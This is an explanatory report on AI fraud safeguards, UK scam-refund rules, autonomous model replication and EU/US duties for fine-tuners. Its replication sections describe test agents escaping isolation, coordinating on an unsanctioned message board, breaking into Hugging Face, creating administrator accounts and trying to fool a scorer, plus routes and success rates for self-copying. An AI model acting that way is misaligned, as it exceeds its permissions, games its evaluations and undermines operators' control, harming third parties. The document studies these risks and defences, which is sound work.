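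Heiding and Lermen are less optimistic about detection in the long run. Attackers have access to the same models and can revise a message until it evades detection. AI also lets them make each email different, which weakens older filters that look for copies of known scams.

### Consent checks at voice-cloning companies

Hosts of voice-cloning services can ask for the consent of the person being imitated, which a text service cannot do. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reviewed products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and found that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

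According to EMEA Tribune's *Consumer Reports finds popular voice cloning tools lack safeguards*, the companies other than Descript and Resemble AI asked customers only to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration. A declaration gives a company grounds to close the account later, but it does not stop a dishonest customer from cloning the voice.

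Consumer Reports recommended that voice-cloning companies require a unique recorded statement of consent. The speaker would read a text written for that request, and the company could compare the recording with the voice the customer wanted to clone. An existing recording, such as an old interview or a voicemail greeting, would not contain that text.

Such a check would take an honest customer who clones their own voice perhaps an extra minute. It would be a much greater problem for someone who has lost their voice to illness and wants to recreate it from old recordings, so a company would need another way to approve these customers. Someone who runs a cloning model at home bypasses the check.

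The review assessed whether companies had safeguards but did not measure how much fraud the safeguards prevented. It is also more than a year and a half old, so the companies may have changed their practices since.

### Marking fakes or authenticating honest messages

Axios reports that Consumer Reports also recommended watermarking AI-generated audio. A watermark could help a social network label a faked celebrity endorsement, but it would do less for someone in Schildhorn's position. A parent on the phone cannot hear the watermark, so the phone company or the handset would have to detect it during the call, and it would have to survive the call's compression.

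If people learned to trust unmarked audio, watermarks could even help fraudsters whose models add no mark.

The alternative is to mark genuine messages. Heiding and Lermen favour digital identity systems that would let recipients check cryptographically that a message came from its stated sender. For example, a bank would sign its emails with a secret key, and the customer's email program would verify the signature. A fraudster could imitate the bank's style perfectly but could not produce the signature without the key.

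Message signing works regardless of which model wrote a fraudulent message, but it needs wide adoption. Customers have little reason to distrust unsigned messages as long as many honest organisations still send them. A signature also proves only who sent a message. A criminal who runs a fake investment firm under its own name could sign every email correctly, and people lose the most money to investment scams.

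### Bans on scam networks

Companies that host models can also search for criminal groups among their customers. According to Heiding and Lermen, OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks, and Anthropic has described similar action against misuse of Claude. Not all of these networks ran scams. Such investigations are better suited to countering fraud than refusals are, because they cover whole accounts instead of single messages.

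The number of networks disrupted is a poor measure of how much fraud the bans prevented, since a banned group may return or switch to another model. Some groups also have large resources. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to organised criminal enterprises based in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour, and Reuters documented such workers having to use language models to deceive their targets. A ban removes one of these enterprises' tools but leaves their staff and bank accounts in place.

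Heiding and Lermen object that these efforts are voluntary and vary between companies. They suggest that governments consider requiring such monitoring and making AI companies liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards.

### The UK's reimbursement rule

A fraudster can send a million messages from a home computer, but each victim's money has to go to an account the fraudster can use. Banks can therefore stop a fraud without knowing how the fraudster persuaded the victim. In this respect they resemble DNA suppliers.

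Britain has tested giving banks a stronger financial reason to prevent authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which the victim personally approves a transfer to the criminal. Since October 2024, the victim's bank has had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. The bank that holds the criminal's account pays half. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100 from the refund, and it can refuse to refund a customer who was not careful enough, unless that customer was vulnerable. The rule does not cover international payments or transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges.

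Before the rule, receiving banks generally paid nothing, so they had little financial reason to look for customers who were collecting stolen money. Payment companies have since added transaction monitoring, warnings and holds on suspicious payments.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, compared the rule's first year with 2023. The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. For claims that the rule covers, the regulator puts the current share at 97%.

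The rule took effect for the whole market at once, so there was no comparison group. The best evidence that it caused the fall is the difference between companies. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. This is consistent with the companies with the most to lose trying hardest, although unusually high rates also tend to fall somewhat by chance.

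UK Finance's figures seem to show the opposite, with APP losses rising 19% to £576 million in 2025. But UK Finance records a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics records it when the payment happened. Investment scams can take a year and a half to be discovered, so many of the claims closed in 2025 probably involve payments made before the rule took effect. Because of this delay, the evaluation cannot yet show whether the rule reduced investment scams, which cause the largest losses.

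### Costs and displacement

Payment companies spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud gives a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. The total cost of refunds did not change, because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller loss.

The benefit could disappear if criminals simply moved to payments outside the rule. Annual losses to international APP scams rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics also estimates that scams not yet reported may have fallen by £18 million. Counting both, and blaming the rule for the entire international increase, the result lies between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million:

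lower estimate: 17 + 18 − 39 = −£4 million

upper estimate: 29 + 18 − 39 = £8 million

Frontier Economics still thinks the rule is likely to have a net benefit, because fraud would probably have grown without it, partly through AI. That is plausible, but nobody has measured by how much. Scams that send money to cryptocurrency exchanges also increased, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, although that growth began before the rule.

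The fall in scams at the worst-affected companies counts against the view of critics quoted by Payment Expert (2026), who call the scheme an "expensive refund mechanism". A scheme that only issued refunds would not have reduced fraud there. The evaluation also found no evidence that people became careless because they expected a refund, as some had feared. However, only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey had heard of the rule, so this may change as more people learn about it.

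### Phone networks and online platforms

Banks act at the end of a fraud, after the criminal has won the victim's trust. According to UK Finance, 66% of APP cases in 2025 began online and 17% began through phone networks. The phone cases tended to involve larger sums and made up 28% of losses, compared with 32% for online cases.

Phone companies can check whether a caller is entitled to use the number displayed and block calls that fail. This helps when a criminal fakes a bank's number. It does not detect a cloned voice on a call from an ordinary mobile, and an unfamiliar number may not seem odd when the caller claims to be in jail. Online platforms can verify advertisers and sellers, which would address fake investment advertisements and goods that never arrive.

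UK Finance wants both industries to have enforceable duties and to contribute financially. Its members pay for most refunds, so they would gain from sharing the cost. The argument still has merit, because a platform that earns money from a fraudulent advertisement has little financial reason to remove it if someone else refunds the victim. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data at the end of the year on which platforms fraudsters use.

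### Who pays

Each arrangement gives a different party a reason to prevent fraud.

| Arrangement | Who pays for prevention | Who bears the loss if the fraud succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and account bans | AI companies, and honest customers they turn away | The victim, or a bank that refunds them |
| Consent checks for cloned voices | Voice-cloning companies and their customers | The victim, or a bank that refunds them |
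| UK reimbursement rule | Banks and other payment companies | The sending and receiving companies, half each, within the rule's limits |
| Duties on platforms and phone networks, as UK Finance proposes | Platforms and phone companies | Shared with banks, if they have to contribute |
| Liability for AI companies, as Heiding and Lermen suggest | AI companies | The AI company, if its safeguards were inadequate |

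The UK rule puts no duties on people who fine-tune models or build products with them. Payment companies bear its costs, which are heaviest for small companies because refunds and fraud controls take a larger share of their revenue. The rule also inconveniences honest customers when banks delay or question their transfers.

Making AI companies liable would give them a stronger reason to investigate their customers, but it would be harder to apply. An email does not normally show whether a model wrote it, or which one. If the fraudster used a downloaded model, the developer could not monitor them or close their account. A bank transfer, by contrast, leaves a record of the companies that sent and received the money, so a regulator can establish who owes the refund without knowing anything about the AI.

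## Autonomous replication

A model that replicates needs hardware, electricity and a network connection for as long as it runs, whereas a fraudster can stop using a model once the victim has paid. Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine since the 1980s, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems". But a capable model takes up many gigabytes and needs a powerful chip, while a worm is a small program that runs on almost any computer.

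### Four conditions

A model can replicate without human help only if four conditions hold together:

- Weights: the system can get a copy of the file that makes up the model.
- Money or accounts: it can pay for machines, or use an account that already has access to them.
- Computing power: it can run the copy on hardware with enough memory.
- Persistence: the copy keeps running when people try to shut it down.

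An agent that copies only the software connecting its model to tools has not replicated under the condition about weights. If the copies keep sending requests to a hosted model, the host can stop them all by closing the accounts they use.

It also matters who wants the copying to happen. A person might launch a replicating system on purpose, as criminals release malware. They would choose a model without refusals, set no spending limit and help when the system got stuck, for example by passing an identity check for it. Alternatively, a system might copy itself against the wishes of the company running it. That company could install safeguards in advance on the machines where the system starts.

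Real cases do not always fit one description. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group reportedly used Claude Code against about thirty targets. The agent carried out most steps on its own, but people had launched it for that purpose. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test without anyone asking them to.

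*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the security expert Alan Woodward as saying that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at the task it was given. Woodward is describing the agent's motive, which matters less for choosing safeguards than the fact that OpenAI had not approved the break-in and wanted to end it.

An agent could seek extra computing power for equally ordinary reasons. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers train models to solve problems by whatever means they can find. It draws on work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tests. More computing power would help with many tasks, so an agent could want it even without a wish to survive.

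### RepliBench and the tests that followed

The UK's AI Security Institute created RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations published in 2025, to measure the separate abilities that replication requires. The tasks include simplified versions of buying computing power from a cloud company and passing a financial service's identity checks. The institute tracked results on 11 of the evaluations, which cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it and keeping access to it. It reported that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025.

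Models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto a machine and stay there. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. In December 2025, the institute thought models were unlikely to manage this outside a laboratory. It had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

Newer tests cover more of the sequence in one attempt. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents in a network with vulnerable machines got a working copy of a model running on another machine. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and GPT-5 in none. The newer Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, and GPT-5.4 in 33%.

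Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were copying the weights of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, so strictly speaking they were launching another model rather than replicating themselves. Qwen models could also copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights and ran on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts. A larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6% to 19%, so size alone does not predict success. A successful copy could then repeat the process on a new target.

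Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes another experiment that reports each stage separately. The agent found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it about 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time, using ready-made tools for the last stage:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

Exploitation, the middle stage, limits the overall rate the most. Perfect exploitation would raise that rate to 70%, while perfect copying would raise it only to 42%. Owners who fix known flaws in their machines therefore make the agent's weakest stage harder.

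In October 2026, Anthropic published its own results on whether models could spread among poorly secured devices such as Android TVs and smart appliances, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could perform the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic warned that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

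These success rates come from prepared targets or simplified conditions. They are better evidence that a model can copy itself onto a machine than that it can stay there once the owner starts looking for it.

### How far copies could spread

Whether the copies multiply or die out depends on how fast people shut them down. Suppose each copy makes *k* attempts to spread before someone stops it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The average number of new copies that each one produces is:

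R = k × p

With a success rate of 33% and two attempts, R is 0.66, so one system would produce about two further copies in total before replication stopped. With six attempts, R is about 2, so the number of copies doubles each generation and passes 1,000 in the tenth. If copies made attempts at a steady rate, halving the time to detection would halve R. The calculation assumes that suitable targets never run out and that nobody fixes their weaknesses, so growth would slow sooner in practice.

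METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes how rogue AI agents could become much more numerous. In this scenario, a model's weights leave the developer's control, copies earn money and spend it on more computing power, and the growing population hides across many small clusters of chips. METR found no decisive barrier to replication on a large scale. It suggested that rogue agents could, for example, earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taking 5% of the market for business email compromise.

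The FBI's figure of $3 billion for reported losses to that crime in 2025 gives a lower income of $150 million. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, an assumed price, that income would pay for:

$150 million ÷ ($2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 8,600 chips for a year

A model the size of gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip, so the number of chips is also roughly the number of copies that could run at once. To reach that number, the system would have to spend all its money on chips and have none of it frozen by banks. It would also compete with human criminals who can use the same models. Each theft would leave a payment for investigators to trace, and a cloud company could cancel the rentals.

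Later assessments give more weight to these obstacles. In early 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its main finding, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, was that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them highly robust against active efforts to shut them down. That assessment came before the break-ins of July 2026 and the stronger models released since.

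Anthropic also expects early replicators to spread slowly and rely on insecure computers that are easy to find. Even slow spread could be hard to reverse. According to Reuters, the company warned that replicating models would have no central off switch and, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to deal with unfamiliar devices.

### The July 2026 break-ins

The Hugging Face incident began while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents gained access to the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

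Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The agents also reached other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another, unnamed service.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents were mainly looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, and their reasoning showed that they recognised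 the attack was out of bounds.

The published accounts do not show replication.

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes stolen credentials, data and code, but no copying of model weights |
| Money or accounts | Agents used other people's credentials, which were already exposed online |
| Computing power | Agents ran commands on outside machines, but the models themselves ran on OpenAI's |
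| Persistence | The agents operated for days before OpenAI recognised the attack, but OpenAI could still shut the models down |

The outside investigation does not settle the matter, because none of its seven agreed questions was about replication. It provides evidence of how much the attack depended on OpenAI's computers. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though Wijk and colleagues also attribute this to the agents finding little that would help them fool the scorer. An agent with a copy of its weights running elsewhere could have continued after its run on OpenAI's computers ended.

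### Cutting off computing power

A replicating model is more vulnerable to hardware controls than a fraudster or a would-be weapon maker. If a cloud company cancels a fraudster's rental, the fraudster still has the scam letters the model wrote. If the company cancels the rental a copy of the model is running on, that copy stops, and any work not saved elsewhere is lost.

Customer identity checks are meant to prevent the rental. They are a real obstacle to a system acting alone, which has no passport, company records or face to show on a video call. They hinder a system much less if it has a human accomplice, who can open the account under their own identity and hand over access. The system could also look for a provider that does not check.

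The July incident also shows that even strict identity checks on new customers do not stop an agent that gets in through an existing one. One agent got into a Modal customer's container, a separate working space on a cloud machine, and used it as a base for further activity, including running code inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reports that the customer's application did not require a login, and Modal says its own platform was not compromised. Providers therefore also need to watch for sudden changes in how an existing account uses its machines.

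A provider can switch off a rented machine very quickly once it knows which one to stop, but recognising the problem takes longer. OpenAI received an alert about the agents' activity on 27 June, but Axios reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

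OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving that family of models, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It was searching for its own models on systems it controlled, whereas a cloud provider would have to find someone else's model among thousands of customers, many of whom run the same open-weight models for legitimate reasons. If copies were spread across several countries, each provider would have to find and remove those on its own systems.

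*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to the Hugging Face incident by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. A developer could then stop a model running on its own machines, but not a copy running on someone else's. Developers would have to report only certain serious events outside structured testing, so they might not have had to report this incident, which began in a test.

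Chip safeguards are weaker still against systems that use small or stolen resources. A system that needs one chip per copy could rent from many providers and stay far below the threshold of about 760 H100s in the US remote-access rule. Smaller models can also run on home computers. A stolen machine has no rental contract to cancel or customer to identify, so its owner has to notice the intruder. Anthropic mainly recommends making insecure systems harder to enter. These routes favour small models, because the largest need several powerful chips working together, which are harder to take over unnoticed.

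Location verification would detect very little of this, because replication moves files, not chips. If a model copied itself from a data centre in Virginia to one in Singapore, the chips in both places would respond to pings as before. The check does not cover televisions or home computers.

It could detect one variant, in which human accomplices move registered chips to a hidden site in another country. After an alarm, investigators could also use a reliable chip register to identify which data centres had hardware capable of running the model. They would still need each data centre's own records to find the copy.

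### Closed and open weights

For a closed model, the developer can block replication by keeping the weights inside its own systems. RAND's security levels describe the people who might steal the weights, but in this case the model itself could steal them. Like a dishonest employee, it may start with access that an outside attacker would have to gain. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control over parts of the company's research environment. Afterwards, OpenAI isolated the affected models' weights in restricted storage and began replacing the keys that protect them.

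A model's large file size helps defenders because several hundred gigabytes take time to copy over a network, and a company can limit how much data leaves the place where it stores weights. With such a limit, an agent could control an ordinary server in the same company and still be unable to take the model out. The limit fails if the agent can change it, so a separate system should enforce it.

An open-weight model already meets the condition about weights, since an agent can download the file. The experiment with Opus 4.6 shows that this affects closed models too, because an agent that cannot reach its own weights may still be able to launch an open-weight model on another machine. The copy would have only the open model's abilities, which are likely to lag those of the best closed models by several months. Good security for weights therefore prevents copies of the most capable systems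 but not replication in general.

### Training a model not to try

Developers can also train a model not to copy itself, even when it has the means. Unlike securing the weights, this training changes what the model tends to do and leaves its access and most of its abilities unchanged. It is most useful when nobody intends replication, such as when an agent might otherwise copy itself to finish a task more easily.

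Other parts of training can work against teaching a model to leave its surroundings alone. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had sometimes earned rewards in training for getting around restrictions, and that it probed its surroundings more often as one training run went on. Impossible tasks made this worse during the July tests. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (about 22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Developers have to avoid rewarding models for interfering with their surroundings, which is difficult across millions of training examples.

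Training offers little protection against a person who launches a replicating system on purpose, because they can undo it by fine-tuning an open-weight model. The AI Security Institute's 2025 report recorded no spontaneous attempts at replication, but later models may behave differently. The July agents did many things that nobody had asked for, and they had far more time and more opportunities to cooperate than agents in most tests.

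### Isolation, credentials and spending limits

A deployer who does not want an agent to replicate can withhold what it would need. Four controls matter most:

- Isolation keeps the agent in an environment separated from the deployer's other systems.
- Limited credentials give each agent its own access, for one purpose and a short time.
- Network restrictions let the agent contact only the services its task requires.
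- Spending limits restrict how much computing power it can rent. At $2 an hour, $50 would pay for one H100 for about a day.

The controls protect against different failures. A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from getting computing power through somebody else's account, as happened in July, but a network restriction might prevent the agent from reaching that account.

OpenAI had some of these controls in place, and they failed together. The test environment had no direct internet access, but its agents could reach a shared internal service for installing software, and many of them used the same credentials for it. The agents used that service both to get out of the environment and to make contact with each other. OpenAI responded by removing the service from the research environment and at first blocking all outgoing network traffic. It also concluded that each important protection needs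 several independent controls, since agents may find a flaw in any single one.

The safeguards around OpenAI's commercial products might have prevented much of the behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and agent software made models over 100 times less prone to compromise outside infrastructure. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record it checked. OpenAI ran these tests itself after the incident. Even a hundredfold reduction may still leave some attempts when a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

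Strict isolation makes agents less useful, because they often need the internet or other people's software to do their work. Many deployers do not use it. Chen and colleagues describe a typical coding agent that runs with all of its user's permissions to open files, run programs and use the network. If such an agent misbehaves, its actions may look like the user's own in the records. The cloud company's identity check does not detect the problem, because the account is valid and belongs to a real customer.

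These deployers get less help from research than they need. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and found plenty of work on attacks and benchmarks, but little on running agents safely day to day or withdrawing their permissions. Only two of the papers were mainly about operations.

Stopping replication requires withdrawing the agent's permissions, because ending its run does not remove what it left behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI could call on its own security staff and an outside firm, CrowdStrike. A small business that gives an agent its cloud password may have nobody to check whether the agent opened another account, and may discover the account only when the bill arrives.

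## Effects on fine-tuners and downstream deployers

Safeguards against dangerous uses of AI also affect companies that use it harmlessly. Suppose a Belgian shop with 20 employees sells swimming-pool supplies online and wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. It could build the assistant on a hosted model, have a provider fine-tune a model on the shop's past conversations, or fine-tune an open-weight model itself on rented chips. Its customers often ask about chlorine and acids, so the shop is more likely than a bookseller to set off a filter meant to block help with chemical weapons.

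### Three ways to build the assistant

If the shop uses a hosted model, it never deals with chip controls, because the provider obtains the hardware. The provider checks the shop's account, sets rules of use and runs its own filters on every conversation. The shop can write instructions that narrow what the assistant talks about, but it cannot retrain the model or switch off the filters. If a filter blocks a question about which pool chemicals are unsafe to store together, the shop can only complain to the provider or pass the customer to an employee. The shop does decide what the assistant can do with its own systems, and could, for example, let it look up orders but require an employee to approve refunds over €50.

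A fine-tuning service lets the shop change how the model answers. If the shop uploads 50,000 past conversations, or about 100 million tokens, the provider may screen the job. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an audit in which an AI agent examines the original model, the fine-tuned model and the training data. The agent's checks include whether the new model refuses harmful requests and whether any bad behaviour extends beyond one subject. It gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider's filters still apply once the assistant is running. The shop normally doesn't receive the altered weights, so it cannot take them to a competitor.

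With an open-weight model, the shop has to run the model itself and provide its own filters, logs and way of dealing with abuse. In return, no AI company can tighten a filter or withdraw the model. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it needs two H100s. At the $2 an hour per chip assumed earlier, renting them all year costs about $35,000. The cloud company checks the shop's identity, but the US remote-access rule does not restrict a Belgian customer who rents two chips.

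### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

EU law uses "provider" for two roles. The provider of a general-purpose AI model is normally the company that trained it. That company has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of an AI system is whoever puts a finished product, such as a chatbot, into service under its own name.

The AI Act does not say when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the large-scale risk that the Act associates with the most advanced models. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing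 used to train the original model.

Suppose the shop's model originally took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly as many as gpt-oss-120b. The threshold is then 10²⁴. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10⁹ weights) × (100 × 10⁶ tokens) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

threshold ÷ fine-tuning: 10²⁴ ÷ (4.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 24,000

The shop's job would take about 29 H100-hours and cost around $60. It would need about 2.4 trillion tokens and $1.4 million of computing to reach the threshold.

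If a modifier does not know how much computing the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. If the developer kept its training figures secret and the shop could not estimate them, the shop's threshold would fall thirtyfold, to about 3.3 × 10²² operations, which is still 800 times the computing the shop used.

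The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, which it calls forward-looking. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does meet the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the company also has to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

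The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Spent entirely on H100s at $2 an hour, that sum would buy about 3 × 10²¹ operations, a tenth of the lower substitute threshold. The Commission could still find that such a change significantly altered the model's systemic risk, because the one-third test is only indicative.

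A company can also become a model provider without training anything. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds it into a product for that market takes on the provider's duties. The shop should therefore read the licence before it downloads a model. For fine-tuning services, the Commission suggests that whoever controls the weights may count as the modifier, which would probably be the company running the service.

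### Duties that apply to the shop now

The shop is unlikely to become a model provider, but it will probably be a system provider on all three routes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name. Since 2 August 2026, such a provider has had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also has to mark generated text in a form that software can detect, with exceptions for uses such as routine editing. Providers of assistants on the market before that date had until 2 December to add the marking.

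If the shop runs a downloaded model, it will usually have to arrange the marking itself.

The EU does not class answering questions about pools as a high-risk use. Much heavier duties would probably apply if the assistant decided which customers could pay in instalments, because the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring as high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses of this kind. Small companies also get simpler documentation requirements and lower penalties.

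The guidelines on modifiers are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August it has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

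Enforcement against model providers could help the shop, because providers must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from that duty. The shop therefore has the most safety work to do and the weakest right to information when it runs such a model itself.

### California and New York

California's legislature took a different approach to modified models in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. A fine-tuner would have become responsible for the result as a new model only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the fine-tuned version would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable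 care that it did not create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

| Rule | Threshold for the modifier | Multiple of the shop's job |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations | 24,000 |
| EU, original unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² operations | 800 |
| EU, original unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 79,000 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million | 710,000 |

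The shop would have had no duties as a modifier under any of these rules, but the rules differ in what they require of the original developer. The EU guidelines transfer duties to large modifiers partly because nobody upstream could foresee the effects of large modifications, which implies that a provider should foresee the effects of small ones. SB 1047 explicitly made the developer responsible for derivatives. A developer cannot supervise people who download its weights, so this clause could have discouraged companies from publishing powerful models, including ones that small businesses wanted to adapt.

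The laws that followed focus on the largest developers. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties, which include publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also targets large developers. Neither law would require the shop to test its assistant.

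### Safeguards lost by accident

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data is harmless. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023, and researchers have since worked out more about when and why it happens.

The largest recent test comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models on five ordinary datasets to make 138 versions, most with only 1,600 training examples. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of requests complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

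The type of data made a large difference. In the main set of seven models, Alpaca, the broadest of three datasets of varied instructions with helpful answers, weakened refusals in all 21 versions trained on it, typically by 22 points. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect. The shop's conversations are also varied questions with helpful answers, so they probably carry more risk than a narrow set of exercises.

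However, a company cannot rely on this distinction. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Cao and colleagues found no such effect on Llama-3.1-8B, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same model on the same mathematics dataset substantially weakened its safety. Different training settings or safety tests may explain the disagreement. Results also vary by chance, differing by up to 26 points when Cao and colleagues repeated the same training three times with different random starting points.

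After fine-tuning, the models' internal signals still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Before fine-tuning, the researchers had built a simple statistical test that used these signals to tell the two apart, and at the end of the request it still worked almost perfectly on every fine-tuned version. But just before the answer began, the signals for harmful requests had drifted towards those for harmless ones, most of all in the models that complied most. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly attributes the problem to a broken link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

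This suggests that developers could repair the link without reteaching the model what is harmful. *RefusalGuard* proposes a training method that protects the signals involved in refusal, and reports that the method kept models much safer while they still learned the mathematics task.

Cao and colleagues graded only the first 128 tokens of each answer, and only for whether the model complied. A model that starts to help may still give useless advice, so the results show that a safeguard has weakened but not how much harm would follow. The models they tested also had at most 32 billion weights, less than half as many as the shop's.

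### Who should test the modified model

Someone has to test the finished version of a fine-tuned model. The original developer cannot test it before it exists, and results vary too much between training runs for the developer to approve a recipe in advance.

When a company uses a fine-tuning service, the provider is in the best position to audit the fine-tuned model. It has the training data and the model from before and after fine-tuning, and it can spread the cost of an automated audit over thousands of customers. Screening the training data alone is not enough. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless-looking examples that weaken safety can usually get past filters designed to catch toxic text.

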